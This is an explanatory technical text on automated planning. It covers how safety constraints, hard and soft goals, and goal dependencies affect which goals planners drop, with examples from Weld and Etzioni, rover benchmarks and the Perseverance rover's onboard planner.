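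Because doing nothing always satisfies the safety constraints, they can never require the planner to prevent harm, although Asimov's First Law also covers harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni considered extending the constraints to harm that other people cause. They expected users to find such a planner extremely annoying and feared that it might spend all its time looking for danger instead of working.

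Their planner applies the constraints while it builds a plan. Before adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out when the effect would cause a breach. If the constraint is "P or Q" and the action makes P false, the breach occurs exactly when Q is false as well. The time for this comparison grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. If a breach is possible, the planner has four responses:

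- It can disavow the breach if the effect was already true at the start. A temporary file that the planner created did not exist at the start, so deleting it does no damage.
- It can confront the breach if the effect occurs only under some condition, by adding a goal that keeps the condition false. Suppose moving a file overwrites another only if both have the same name. The planner then makes sure that no file of that name is in the way.
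- It can evade the breach by satisfying the constraint in another way, for instance by copying a file to tape before deleting it.
- Otherwise it must refuse the action and look for another way to reach its goal.

In the disk example, the files existed at the start and deleting them has an unconditional effect, so the planner must either back them up or refuse to delete them. If it refuses every action that would free enough space, it does not carry out the order, which is what Weld and Etzioni intend.

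Their planner has no resource budget. In a planner with one, the backup would use time or energy, which might leave too little for another goal. A planner can never drop a hard requirement in favor of a goal, but it may have to drop goals to free resources for the precautions needed to meet that requirement.

Restore conditions have a lower rank. Suppose a user asks a program to search old mail and the program has to uncompress some files to do so. It should compress them again afterwards, but if it can't, it should still carry out the search. The formal condition is

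C holds in W₀ ⇒ C holds in Wₙ, or the goal itself requires C to be false.

The planner first finds a plan for the user's goal without considering tidiness. It then turns each broken restore condition into a cleanup goal and tries to extend the plan to achieve it. If it runs out of ways to achieve a cleanup goal, it abandons that goal and moves on to the next. A restore condition is therefore a kind of soft goal that ranks below every goal the user gives.

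This procedure is more lenient than the definition. Suppose either of two actions would achieve the user's goal, and only the first leaves a mess that nothing can clean up. The planner may pick the first, fail to clean up and return the plan anyway, even though the goal did not require the mess. Weld and Etzioni could have made the planner reconsider its choice, but that might mean searching through every possible plan. They report that the problem did not arise in the cases they investigated, because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse. Many accidents are not easy to reverse, so a safety requirement written as a restore condition could fail in this way.

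The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions: the planner knows the starting state completely, nothing else changes the world while it works, and every action has a predictable effect. Weld and Etzioni describe the paper as a "call to arms" and offer definitions and an algorithm, but no experiments.

### Writing a requirement that the planner cannot drop

Partial satisfaction planners represent soft goals in different ways, so the change that makes a requirement hard depends on the planner.

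An anytime search like that of SapaPS can enforce hard goals with one extra test, recording a plan only if its final state contains all of them. The search must still extend states that fail the test, because a later action may achieve the missing goals. The null plan usually fails, so the search may begin with no plan on record. Until it finds a valid one, it cannot discard branches by comparing them with the best plan so far, and anyone who interrupts it gets no plan. The estimate must also keep every hard goal. SapaPS removes goals from its relaxed plan when they seem to cost more than they are worth, and removing a hard goal would leave out costs that every valid plan incurs.

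Keyder and Geffner's translation replaces each soft goal with a compulsory one that the planner can achieve through either of two actions. *Collect* works only if the original goal holds at the end of the plan, while *forgo* gives up the goal and incurs a penalty. Deleting the *forgo* action for a safety requirement forces every plan that solves the translated problem to satisfy that requirement at the end. If the rover must finish within radio range, every such plan ends within range, however much utility the rover could have gained outside it.

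A satisfiability planner such as MSATPLAN already encodes the rules of planning as hard clauses, and the designer can add another stating that the requirement is true at the last time step. The solver then rejects any plan that breaks the requirement, just as it rejects one in which the rover photographs a rock it has not reached. Since the encoding has separate variables for each time step, the designer can also write one such clause per step to enforce the requirement throughout the plan. iPUD, the integer-programming planner, normally removes the constraint that makes a goal compulsory, so the designer only has to keep that constraint for the required goal.

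When particular actions are dangerous, the designer can remove them. Suppose location 2 has soft sand that could trap the rover. Deleting the drives to it from locations 0, 1 and 3 ensures that no plan sends the rover there. If an action is dangerous only in some circumstances, the designer can add a precondition that rules out just those cases. For example, adding "arm stowed" to the preconditions of every drive prevents the rover from driving with its arm out. Removing an action also improves the planner's estimates. A relaxed plan cannot use a deleted drive, so the planner immediately detects that Image2 is unreachable.

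For a requirement about resources, the designer can set part of the budget aside. If the rover has *b* units of energy and must keep *r* in reserve, the planner gets the bound

c(π) ≤ b − r.

With 8 units and a reserve of 2, the planner can use 6. That is enough for one image, worth 3. Without the reserve, it would have collected Image1 and Sample1, together worth 8. When the reserve was a soft goal, the explanation tool presented it as something a scientist could exchange for a rock sample. Here the reserve is left out of the planner's input, so the planner can't offer that exchange.

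A fixed reserve is easier for a planner to handle than a general instruction to use as little as possible. Weld and Etzioni suggest a constraint that would make a planner minimize its use of a valuable resource, but they point out that the planner might then have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least. Checking a plan against a fixed limit requires only adding up its predicted resource use. However, the reserve is only as reliable as those predictions. If a drive uses 2 units more than predicted, the reserve is gone even though the plan respected it. The reserve also protects the rover throughout the plan only if the battery never recharges. A rover that recharges could nearly drain its battery in the morning and still have the required amount by evening.

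### Rules for the whole course of a plan

The first two methods, testing the final state and deleting the *forgo* action, both allow a plan to violate any requirement partway through, as long as it meets the requirement again by the end.

Suppose the designer tries to keep the rover out of the sand with the hard goal "not at location 2". With 11 units of energy, the best plan without this goal collects Image1, Sample1 and Image2, for a utility of 11. If the rover visits location 1 first, it finishes in the sand and the plan is invalid. But it can take the image at location 2 first and then drive to location 1. This route also uses 11 units of energy and satisfies the hard goal, so the planner can still reach a utility of 11 by sending the rover into the sand. If the rule covered the whole plan, the best choice would be Image1 and Sample1, with a utility of 8.

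The remedy is to add a fact that records whether the plan has kept the rule. The designer makes the following changes to the problem:

1. The new fact, "never entered the sand", is true at the start.
2. Every drive to location 2 has the fact in its list of deletions.
3. No action has the fact in its list of additions.
4. The fact is a hard goal.

Once the fact becomes false, nothing can make it true again, so if it holds in the final state, it held in every earlier one. The planner therefore only needs to check the final state. It can also discard a branch as soon as the rover enters the sand, because no continuation can be valid.

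For a rule this simple, deleting the drives would work just as well. The recorded fact is more useful if a breach depends on what happened earlier. Suppose the sand can bear the rover once but not twice. The designer can add a second fact, "sand untouched", which the first visit makes false. Each drive to location 2 then has two versions, one for untouched sand and one for sand the rover has already crossed, and only the second deletes the recorded fact that no rule has been broken.

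Relaxed plans ignore deletions, so the planner keeps counting Image2 among the goals it can still gain and may spend time on plans that go through the sand. It eventually rejects these plans because it tests the final state against the real facts. The remedy works only if the recorded fact is a hard goal. If it were a soft goal, the planner could give up its utility with the first breach, and later breaches would lose no further utility.

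Designers can also state such rules directly in PDDL3, a version of the standard language for describing planning problems. PDDL3 has a separate section for constraints on the whole course of a plan. The rule about the sand takes two lines:

```
(:constraints
  (always (not (at rover location2))))
```

The keyword *always* requires a condition to hold in every state from first to last. Other keywords allow a condition to become true at most once, require it to hold by a certain time, or require one condition to hold before another. A planner that handles only goals on the final state can still use these rules if someone first translates them into facts that record whether each rule has been followed.

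The PDDL3 rule differs from a dont-disturb constraint if the rover starts in the sand. *Always* is then false from the beginning, so no plan is valid, even one that drives the rover out. Under Weld and Etzioni's definition, dont-disturb protects only a condition that holds at the start, so the rover may leave the sand and drive back in any number of times. A designer who wants the rover to leave and stay out has to write a different rule.

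PDDL3 can also make the same rule soft. If the designer wraps the condition in the keyword *preference* and names it, a plan may break it and incur a penalty. Benton uses such discrete penalties for deadlines. If a satellite's observations do more harm the later they come, a series of deadlines, each with its own penalty, approximates the rising harm. This is reasonable for lateness, where a little more delay does a little more harm. Making the sand rule soft would let the planner trade the safety requirement against other goals.

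### How Mars missions separate rules from requests

NASA's Mars missions have long separated safety rules from scientific requests. On the Mars Exploration Rover mission, engineers planned each day's activities with MAPGEN, a program that ran on the ground. The plans it drafted followed the mission's flight rules, such as which activities must not overlap. The scientists' requests had priorities and competed for the available time and energy. When an engineer moved an activity by hand, MAPGEN shifted others to keep the plan within the rules.

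The planner for the Perseverance rover makes such decisions on Mars. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that it took over scheduling the rover's activities on October 5, 2023. Earlier rovers followed fixed timetables in which engineers allowed extra time and energy for each activity, which is another way of setting part of the budget aside. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the Curiosity rover which found that activities finished more than 20% early on average, and that much of the time and energy saved went unused. Perseverance's planner can measure the time and energy left and use them for more work.

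Rabideau and Benowitz (2017), in *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover*, describe how an early version divided activities into two classes. Mandatory activities are the ones that the team on Earth fully expects the rover to carry out, and the team has to make sure that there are enough resources for them under normal conditions. Optional activities are worth doing if resources are left over. The prototype applied these rules:

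| | Mandatory activities | Optional activities |
|---|---|---|
| Order in which the planner considers them | Before all optional activities | After all mandatory activities |
| Minimum battery charge at all times | Applies | Applies |
| Battery charge required when the next plan takes over | Does not apply | Applies |
| Limit on data collected before the next plan takes over | Does not apply | Applies |
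| If an activity exceeds its expected duration | It may continue | The rover aborts it |

Perseverance's plans have two limits on battery charge, a minimum throughout the plan and a required charge at the end. A nuclear power source continuously charges the battery, so a plan could meet the end requirement even if the charge fell dangerously low partway through. The minimum is therefore a hard constraint at every point in the plan. The required charge at the end protects the next plan's activities, and a mandatory activity may use some of it.

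A mandatory activity is still not a hard goal in the sense used by partial satisfaction planners, because the prototype could leave one out and schedule the others instead of reporting that no valid plan existed. The prototype considered activities in order of priority, gave each one the earliest start time that broke no constraint, and left out any that did not fit. Mandatory activities therefore had priority for resources, but the planner did not relax limits such as the minimum charge to fit them in.

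This method can drop an activity that would have fit. Rabideau and Benowitz give the example of two activities that cannot run at the same time. The first has higher priority and can start whenever the rover is free, while the second must start at the beginning of the schedule. The planner puts the first activity at the beginning and then has no place for the second, although both would fit in the opposite order. It does not move an activity after placing it, though it can build a new schedule later. The developers accepted this because the rover's computer is slow and the planner gets only a share of it. The team on Earth sets the order of priorities, which therefore has a large effect on what the rover leaves out.

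The version on Mars keeps the distinction. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) lists communication, mandatory and optional activities as its three types, and reports that operators set limits on battery charge during the plan and at its end. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes optional activities as "desired (not required)". The mission never switched on some of the other features built for trading resources, such as groups of alternative activities from which the planner would pick the one that fits.

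Waldram also describes a safety requirement that removes one of the planner's options. The planner normally lets the rover sleep between activities to save energy. But switching the sample-handling arm's heater on or off puts extra load on the arm, which could damage it or trigger fault protection. Operators therefore force the rover to stay awake through several activities in a row, even though this uses more energy.

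Perseverance has safeguards beyond the plan itself. Operators must plan each drive so that the predicted battery charge stays at or above 40%, and the rover can cut the drive short if the actual charge gets too low. Gaines describes further layers of protection beneath the planner, including monitors for power use, battery charge and temperature, which also guard against mistakes in commands from Earth. The planner cannot change the times reserved for communication, and it can start activities only through the usual command sequences. These checks matter because Weld and Etzioni's assumptions do not hold in the real world. A plan whose predictions stay within every limit can still break one if a motor is colder or a drive longer than predicted.

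Before the planner went into service, Parjan and Gaines's team checked 154 requirements in 32 sets of tests. They resolved 57 anomalies by changing the software or by working around the fault, for instance with a new operating rule. Gaines counted five anomaly reports from the planner's first year on Mars that involved flaws in its software. Two anomalies led to the loss of an activity, but none stopped the mission from using the planner in the next planning cycle. Chien (2026) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that the planner had run more than 400 plans covering over 700 Martian days by December 2025.

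In an earlier talk with the same title, Chien (2025) reported an informal count covering more than 300 Martian days, in which the rover carried out 96% of its optional activities. These activities added about 7.7% to those that scientists and engineers had requested directly. The high success rate suggests the rover usually had resources to spare, so these figures are better evidence that the planner uses spare energy than that it chooses well when energy is scarce.

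## Whether dependencies change which goals are dropped

An additive model needs only one number per goal, and any partial satisfaction planner can use it. Values for groups of goals take more work to write down and can slow the search. The extra work is worthwhile only if it leads the planner to keep a better set of goals than it would with a well-chosen fixed value for each goal.

### What fixed weights cannot reproduce

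For two shoes worth 10 as a pair and nothing separately, fixed weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ would have to satisfy

w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 and w₁ + w₂ = 10,

which is impossible. A planner could still make the right choices with the wrong totals, but fixed weights can fail there too. Suppose each shoe costs 4. The pair is worth buying and a single shoe is not. A net-benefit planner buys the pair only if the weights add up to more than 8, so at least one of them must be above 4. If the shop has only that shoe left, the planner buys it. If the designer lowers both weights to 4, the planner no longer has a reason to buy the pair.

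With a cost bound, only the ranking of the sets matters, but fixed weights can get this wrong too, as in the rover example. The rover's scientists value each image at 3 and each sample at 5, with a bonus of 4 for both images. With 7 units of energy, the rover can achieve only one goal, and the best choice is Sample1, so Sample1 must have a higher weight than Image2. With 8 units, the best choice is both images, worth 10, ahead of Image1 and Sample1, worth 8. Both pairs contain Image1, so Image2 must now have a higher weight than Sample1. No fixed weights meet both conditions.

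Fixed weights can give the right answer to one problem at a time. If the designer knows that the rover has 8 units, raising the weight of each image to 6 makes the planner take both. With 7 units, the same weights would make it choose an image over the more valuable sample. To adjust the weights, the designer must already know the best set of goals, which the planner is supposed to find.

When two goals share actions, a planner sometimes pursues both without a bonus for achieving them together. The additive planner, for example, already observes the same rock twice because both observations need only one drive. Dependencies are more likely to change which goals are dropped when related goals are far apart, as the two images are, or when one goal makes another redundant.

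### Adding goals instead of dependencies

The impossibility applies only to weights on the original goals. If every group of goals has a positive value, adding Benton's dummy goals lets fixed weights give exactly the right totals. In Keyder and Geffner's translation, a zero-cost action that requires Image1 and Image2 achieves the dummy goal "both images" after the real plan ends. Speck writes that this translation is the most common method for net-benefit problems in practice, so complements fit easily into existing planners.

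The translation also covers penalties, and therefore substitutes, so fixed weights can represent any set of GAI values if the designer adds enough goals. But negative values still make estimates based on relaxed plans inaccurate. Suppose each of two cars costs 8 and is worth 10 alone, but the pair is worth only 14. Buying one car gives a net benefit of 2, but buying both gives a loss of 2. An estimate that omits the penalty counts a gain of 2 for each car, for a total gain of 4.

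The planner detects the loss only when it extends a plan to the second car and calculates the real value. It can still return the plan with one car, but in a problem with many substitutes, it may spend most of its time on combinations that turn out to be bad.

### Estimates that ignore dependencies

Benton reports an experiment on how much such errors matter. It compared SPUDS, which includes group values in its estimates, with two other planners. One was iPUD, which turns the whole problem into an integer program. The other was SapaPS, which leaves group values out of its estimates but counts them when calculating the value of a plan it has found. The experiment therefore tested whether a planner needs to account for dependencies during search. A planner that ignored them altogether might have done worse than SapaPS.

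The 80 problems came from four competition domains. A program chose the costs, utilities and dependencies at random, within limits that made each domain test something different:

| Domain | Task | Costs and dependencies | Likely error if the estimate ignores dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenotravel | Fly people between cities | A single goal costs about as much as it is worth, and certain groups of people in the right places change the total considerably | Dropping goals that are worthwhile together |
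| TPP | Drive to markets and buy goods | An item costs about as much as it is worth alone, but some items are worth more together | Dropping goals that are worthwhile together |
| Satellite | Turn satellites and take pictures | Actions are cheap and sets of images are valuable, but some combinations lower the total | Keeping too many goals |
| Rovers | Collect images and samples | Some data become redundant together, and driving is costly | Keeping the wrong combination |

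Benton compares the purchases in TPP to those for building a crate, which requires wood, nails, a hammer and a saw. Suppose each item costs 5 and is worth 4 alone, and having all four earns a bonus of 20. Buying everything gives a net benefit of 16. SapaPS counts the bonus only if it reaches the full set. Its estimate treats each purchase as a loss of 1, so it finds nothing to gain and stops with the null plan.

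Each planner had 600 seconds per problem. SapaPS did poorly in zenotravel and TPP, where achieving a single goal often cost more than the goal was worth. SPUDS did best with the heuristic that builds a relaxed plan and then selects its most profitable part. With that heuristic, it found a better plan than every other method on 22 of the 80 problems, and on 45 its plan was the best or within 0.1% of the best.

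The other two heuristics also included the group values, but their cruder cost estimates limited how much this helped. One added up the costs of an action's preconditions as if they shared no steps. It did about as well as the other methods on easier problems but fell behind the relaxed-plan heuristic on larger ones. The other counted only the most expensive precondition or goal, and on the rovers problems it never found anything better than the null plan.

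SPUDS with its best heuristic did better than iPUD on 8 of the 20 rovers problems. Some of the better plans needed more time periods than iPUD allowed at first. iPUD did well on several of the other problems, but in zenotravel and TPP it could not find good plans as the problems got larger.

SPUDS took 3 to 200 times as long as SapaPS to evaluate each state, with the largest slowdowns on the larger problems. It made up for this by examining states that were more promising. Even after 2 seconds, SPUDS with its best heuristic had the best plan on 16 of the 44 larger problems.

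The experiment's design favored SPUDS in two of the domains, zenotravel and TPP. Single goals there were usually unprofitable, so an estimate that ignored the group values was almost certain to fail. Real problems can have this structure, as the crate does, but the experiment cannot show how common it is.

In a later test, Benton changed the rewards and compared SPUDS with a heuristic that counts actions and ignores their order. He made individual goals in the satellite and rovers domains more valuable, with more positive dependencies and weaker negative ones. The heuristic that had found only null plans in rovers now found plans with a positive net benefit. In TPP, the methods gave nearly the same plan values in every variation he tried, so he left that domain out of the discussion. The choice of rewards therefore strongly affects which method looks best. The second test did not include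 SapaPS, so we don't know whether it would have done better with the new rewards.

The later test also revealed a risk of planning for combinations of goals. Suppose a traveler wants a flight, a hotel and a rental car. A planner may correctly identify all three as the best set but run out of time after booking only the car. Benton suggests that SPUDS sometimes lost utility this way. The heuristic that counted actions led the planner to pursue more goals at the start, which could produce better plans when time was short.

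### Comparing two solvers

Russell and Holden compared their planner MSATPLAN, which uses a Max-SAT solver, with their own version of iPUD. They used problems from six competition domains and made ten versions of each, with plan lengths from 1 to 10 time steps. Both planners had 30 minutes to find and prove the best plan for each version. Russell and Holden repeated the experiment three times with new random costs and utilities. The table shows which planner solved more problems and by how much:

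| Domain | Planner that solved more | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | MSATPLAN | 233% |
| Truck | MSATPLAN | 107% |
| DriverLog | iPUD | 27% |
| ZenoTravel | iPUD | 40% |
| Rovers | iPUD | 2% |

Russell and Holden could not make a fair comparison in the sixth domain, Pathways. iPUD must first translate each problem into another format, and it almost never finished within 30 minutes on most of the Pathways problems. They also did not have the commercial solver that the original iPUD used, so they replaced it with an open-source one. The margins may be due as much to that solver as to integer programming.

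Both planners received the same group values and looked for the same optimal plans, so the experiment can help someone choose a solver for dependent goals, but it cannot show whether modeling dependencies leads to better choices of goals. Testing that would require a third planner that gives each goal a fixed value, and scoring its plans with the full utility function.

A planner that gave each goal a fixed value might have done fairly well on these problems. Each achieved goal contributed between 100 and 200 units of utility, depending on other goals, while each action cost between 1 and 30. A fixed value of 150 would never have been wrong by more than 50. Most goals would still have looked worth several actions, so the planner might often have kept the same goals as one that accounted for dependencies. Russell and Holden call their ranges "somewhat arbitrary" and chose them so that longer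 plans would tend to earn more.

### Preferences from geologists

Estlin and Gaines ran a more direct test, with dependencies based on conversations with planetary geologists. They compared three versions of the ASPEN planner that differed only in how they selected the next goal. One counted the bonuses for combinations of goals, one counted only individual rewards, and one chose at random.

Three simulated rovers had one Martian day to explore a region 30 meters square. Each rover could usually achieve about 10 goals, but a problem could contain as many as 78. At each rock, the planner could schedule a long-range image worth 12 to 25, a close-up image worth 7 to 20, and a spectrometer reading worth 2 to 15. Two observations of the same rock could earn a bonus. For a long-range image and a spectrometer reading, the bonus was usually 2.25 times their combined value, but 10 times in one case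 out of ten. Each possible bonus had a one-half chance of being removed.

Each version planned 30 problems five times. The version that counted bonuses scored significantly higher than the other two. All three achieved about the same number of goals, so the higher score came from keeping different ones. This is the clearest evidence that dependencies can change which goals a planner drops. The three versions also took about the same time, which suggests that counting bonuses need not make planning much slower.

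The version with fixed rewards scored lowest, below random selection, though the difference between the two was statistically significant only in the middle of the runs. It avoided spectrometer readings because they had the lowest individual rewards, so it missed the most valuable pairs. Suppose two rocks each offer an image worth 20 and a reading worth 10. Taking both images earns 40, while taking the image and the reading at one rock earns 97.5, including a bonus of 67.5 for the pair.

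Adjusting the fixed weights would not fully solve this. If every image has weight *a* and every reading has weight *c*, the pair at one rock scores *a* + *c*, which can't be higher than both the 2*a* for two images and the 2*c* for two readings. The extra driving to a second rock could still lead the planner to choose the pair. Estlin and Gaines did not test adjusted weights or a simple rule such as finishing one rock before moving to the next, so we don't know how much of the improvement a simpler method could achieve.

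The bonuses were also large, and all of them were positive. The researchers scored every plan with the same formula, but only one version used that formula to select goals, so that version had a built-in advantage. The geologists did not judge the finished plans.

*Coordinating Multiple Rovers with Interdependent Science Objectives* (Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with a system in which a central planner divides the goals among the rovers and each rover makes its own detailed plan. The problems had 30 to 90 goals, and the rovers had two Martian days. As before, counting the bonuses led to significantly higher scores at all but the first few stages of planning, and planning took no longer. At most stages, the plans that counted bonuses contained fewer goals than those of the other two versions, and the rovers drove up to 15% less. The test used similar bonuses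 and was also a simulation, so it strengthens the evidence about planning more than the evidence about real preferences.

Tech Briefs describes another dependency, which comes from an actual scientific task. When a rover explores a large feature such as a crater or a channel, the value of an observation depends partly on how much ground it adds to what the plan already covers. Software developed for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculates the added coverage from the terrain and the rover's instruments, and users can give some areas priority over others. This removes one of the main burdens of modeling dependencies, because nobody has to write down a value for every combination of observations.

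Evidence from ordinary users is weaker because the studies of planning explanations did not use people's own preferences. If Eifler and Hoffmann are right that a utility function cannot express such preferences, then neither fixed values nor values for groups of goals could express them.

Newer planners handle dependencies more easily, but work on them has not settled how often dependencies change which goals are dropped. For example, Speck and Katz measured how many problems their symbolic planner solved, not whether it kept better goals than a planner with fixed values.

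The Perseverance mission is a small piece of evidence on the other side, since it never used its planner's groups of alternative activities, a simple kind of substitute. Operators can choose between alternatives themselves before they send the plan, so they may need less help from the planner than a robot that has to choose its own goals.

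## When a weighted safety requirement is dropped

If a designer writes a safety requirement as a soft goal, the planner compares the requirement's utility, or weight, with the value of everything else it could achieve. Dependencies between ordinary goals then affect safety too. For example, a bonus for a second photograph can be enough to make a rover give up its energy reserve, even if the reserve's weight hasn't changed.

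### What the weight has to exceed

Call the requirement's weight *w*. Every valid plan either keeps the requirement or breaks it. Let *K* be the most that a plan can gain from the other goals while keeping it, and *B* the most that a plan can gain while breaking it. In a net-benefit problem, both figures are net of action costs. The best plan that keeps the requirement scores *K* + *w*, and the best plan that breaks it scores *B*. An optimal planner therefore drops the requirement exactly when

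B − K > w.

If the two sides are equal, the plans tie and the planner may return either. If no plan can satisfy the requirement, the planner drops it regardless of its weight.

With 8 units of energy and a required reserve of 2, the rover can earn 3 by keeping the reserve or 8 by breaking it. The difference is 5, so the planner breaks the reserve at any weight below 5. With the bonus for photographing both rocks, breaking the reserve earns 10 and the threshold rises to 7. Once the scientists add the bonus, a weight of 6 is no longer enough to protect the reserve.

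The threshold also depends on how much energy the rover has at the start:

| Energy | Best utility, reserve kept | Best utility, reserve broken | Weight must exceed | Weight must exceed, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 5 |

Without the bonus, a weight of 4 protects the reserve at every level in the table except 8 units. A designer who tested this weight only at 7 and 9 units would miss the failure. The threshold jumps because the last 2 units are only sometimes enough to achieve an extra goal.

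Deducting energy use from utility changes the threshold again. If each unit of energy cancels half a unit of utility, the single image has a net benefit of 0.5 and the pair at location 1 has a net benefit of 4. The threshold falls from 5 to 3.5 because the plan that breaks the reserve also uses more energy. For a requirement that takes work to meet, this deduction has the opposite effect because the precaution itself lowers *K*.

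### Weights too large to outbid

A dominance weight is a utility so large that no combination of other goals can outweigh it. Let *U* be the total utility of all other goals, including any bonuses. If a plan can keep the requirement at no counted cost, *K* is at least zero. Since *B* cannot exceed *U*, *B* − *K* is at most *U*, and any weight above *U* is large enough.

The rover's four goals and the bonus add up to 3 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 20, so a weight of 21 is enough. This is three times the real threshold of 7, but the designer can find it by addition, whereas finding the 7 requires solving the planning problem twice, with and without the reserve. If some groups of goals have negative values, the designer must add their absolute values to the total, because the best plan that keeps the requirement might incur them.

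Under net benefit, a weight above *U* may not be enough. Suppose *U* is 20 and meeting the requirement takes a precaution that costs 30, in the same units as utility. A planner that gives the requirement a weight of 21 will drop it, even if no other goal conflicts with it, because the precaution costs more than the weight. The weight must exceed *U* plus the cost of the cheapest plan that keeps the requirement, which here is 20 + 30 = 50.

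The guarantee holds only for the current list of goals. If the scientists later add an observation worth 25 that uses all 8 units, *B* − *K* becomes 25 − 3 = 22, and the weight of 21 is too low. Someone has to recalculate the weight whenever goals, bonuses or costs change. This is easy to forget, especially when software proposes the goals, as in Estlin and Gaines's rover system.

A very large weight can help a Max-SAT solver, which minimizes the total weight of violated clauses. Russell and Holden explain that the solver can treat a soft clause as hard once its weight exceeds the total for the best solution found so far, because any solution that violated the clause would be worse. The rover's null plan keeps the reserve and violates clauses with a total weight of 20 for the missed goals and bonus. A solver that starts from this plan can therefore treat a reserve clause with a weight of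 21 as hard immediately.

This shortcut speeds up the search without changing which plan is best. It also differs from having the designer write the clause as hard. If every plan breaks the requirement, every solution's total includes the clause's weight, so the solver never treats the clause as hard, and it returns a plan that breaks the requirement. If the designer had written the clause as hard, the solver would report that no solution exists.

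### Goals that count only if the requirement holds

Instead of raising the requirement's weight, the designer can remove the profit from breaking it. In the formula for generalized additive independence (GAI), this means adding the safety requirement *R* to every group of goals and leaving the values alone:

u(G′) = Σ f(Gₖ), summed over every group Gₖ for which Gₖ ∪ {R} lies inside G′.

Image1's value of 3 and the bonus for both images now depend on keeping the reserve intact. With 8 units, a plan that breaks the reserve earns nothing, whatever it photographs or samples, while a plan that keeps it can still earn 3. *B* − *K* is 0 − 3 = −3, so the planner keeps the reserve even if it has no weight of its own. The later observation worth 25 doesn't change this, provided it also requires an intact reserve.

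If even one goal lacks the requirement, the planner may again gain by breaking the reserve. Suppose someone adds a goal to sample the rock at location 2, worth 5, and forgets to attach the requirement. Driving there and taking the sample uses 7 units. The planner earns 5 by breaking the reserve and only 3 by keeping it, so it breaks the reserve.

Plans can also tie in value. If the rover starts with 6 units, it cannot achieve any goal while keeping 2 in reserve, and any image it takes by using the reserve is worth nothing. Under a cost bound, the planner then has no reason to prefer the null plan to a pointless drive that uses up the reserve. Giving the reserve a small weight of its own breaks the tie.

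If the requirement takes work to meet, a small weight may not be enough to make the planner meet it. If the precaution again costs 30, and the other goals are worth 20 in total, a net-benefit planner loses at least 10 by taking the precaution and nothing by doing nothing, so it leaves the hazard as it was. The requirement's weight has to exceed the cost of meeting it, although it no longer has to exceed the value of the other goals.

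Conditional values also cause a problem if a drive uses more energy than predicted and the reserve is permanently lost. Every remaining goal then has no value in the plan, so the objective no longer favors continuing the science, even where doing so would cause no further harm.

This method does not require a planner built for goal dependencies. In Keyder and Geffner's translation, "Image1 and reserve intact" can be a dummy goal, just as "both images" was. Relaxed plans remain too optimistic while the reserve is intact, because they ignore that spending energy will destroy it. Once the reserve is gone and the rover cannot regain it, the estimate correctly falls to zero.

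### Interrupted and inexact search

A dominance weight and conditional values ensure only that an *optimal* plan satisfies the requirement. If the search is interrupted, whether the plan it returns satisfies the requirement depends largely on whether the null plan does.

If the search starts by recording the null plan, which uses no resources, interrupting it can't leave the rover with a plan that breaks the reserve. When the reserve has a weight of 21, the null plan scores 21 and no plan that breaks the reserve scores more than 20. With conditional values, the null plan and every plan that breaks the reserve score zero. The search replaces its recorded plan only when it finds a higher score, so it never records a plan that breaks the reserve.

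Now suppose the rover starts with its camera uncovered and should end with it covered against dust. With a dominance weight, the search may first record a plan that collects Image1 and Sample1 but leaves the camera uncovered. A user who stops the search then gets a valid plan worth 8, with no warning about the camera. With conditional values, the same plan earns nothing, so the search keeps the null plan, which also violates the requirement by leaving the camera uncovered.

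Max-SAT solvers that use branch and bound have the same weakness. Russell and Holden point out that a solver stopped early could return the empty plan.

Inaccurate estimates can make a planner drop the requirement even if nobody interrupts the search. If SapaPS overestimates the cost of covering the camera at 25, the cost exceeds the goal's weight of 21, so its estimate leaves out that goal and the search may discard the branch that leads to the best plan. When goals have conditional values, an estimate that ignores dependencies assigns no value to covering the camera or to any photograph, so the planner may pursue none of them.

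Keyder and Geffner blamed an uninformative heuristic for plans that gave up every soft goal. An equally uninformative heuristic could also lead a planner to give up a safety requirement, whatever its weight, if achieving it required an action.

Extremely large weights create the reverse problem. Suppose the designer gives the reserve a weight of one million, and the planner stops when its plan is within 0.1% of the best possible score. That tolerance is about 1,000 units of utility, while the rover's other goals are worth 20 altogether. The planner can therefore stop at the null plan, which keeps the reserve but achieves none of the science goals.

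### Planning studies with weighted harms

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, come close to testing weighted safety goals directly. They define a side effect as any change a plan causes that is not part of its goal. In one example, a robot truck must reach a factory but leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter oily squares. The direct route cuts off a beaver from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon from a fountain. The truck can clean at most three squares, and a plan that includes cleaning leaves only one of the three animal goals out of reach.

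The planner treats the truck's own goal as a hard goal and adapts Keyder and Geffner's translation to penalize side effects. After the truck arrives, the plan must account for each goal that another agent might have. It incurs a penalty equal to the goal's weight if that agent can no longer achieve the goal, and no penalty otherwise. Ordinary actions carry no penalty in the translated problem, so the planner will take any detour to avoid a side effect. It accepts a side effect only if the truck's goal requires it or if avoiding it would cause other side effects with at least the same total weight.

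In this method, each weight can be the probability that the next agent will want a particular goal. The planner then minimizes the chance of blocking whatever that agent wants, and the designer can set the weights by estimating those probabilities. A weight that compares a rover's reserve with a photograph can't be interpreted this way.

Klassen and colleagues compared ordinary planning with three ways of limiting side effects. One minimizes the number of changed facts, one protects other agents' goals, and one protects the particular plans those agents would follow. Leaving out two problems that only add irrelevant objects to another, their results cover ten problems:

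| What the planner might block | Number at risk | Blocked by ordinary planning | Blocked when the planner minimized this harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other agents' goals | 27 | 6 | 1 |
| Other agents' ways of reaching goals | 52 | 40 | 11 |

Penalizing the right harm made a large difference, but penalizing a poor substitute could make things worse. In one problem, minimizing the number of changed facts cut it from six to two but made another agent's goal impossible, whereas ordinary planning had blocked no other agent's goal. Planning to avoid side effects also took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning.

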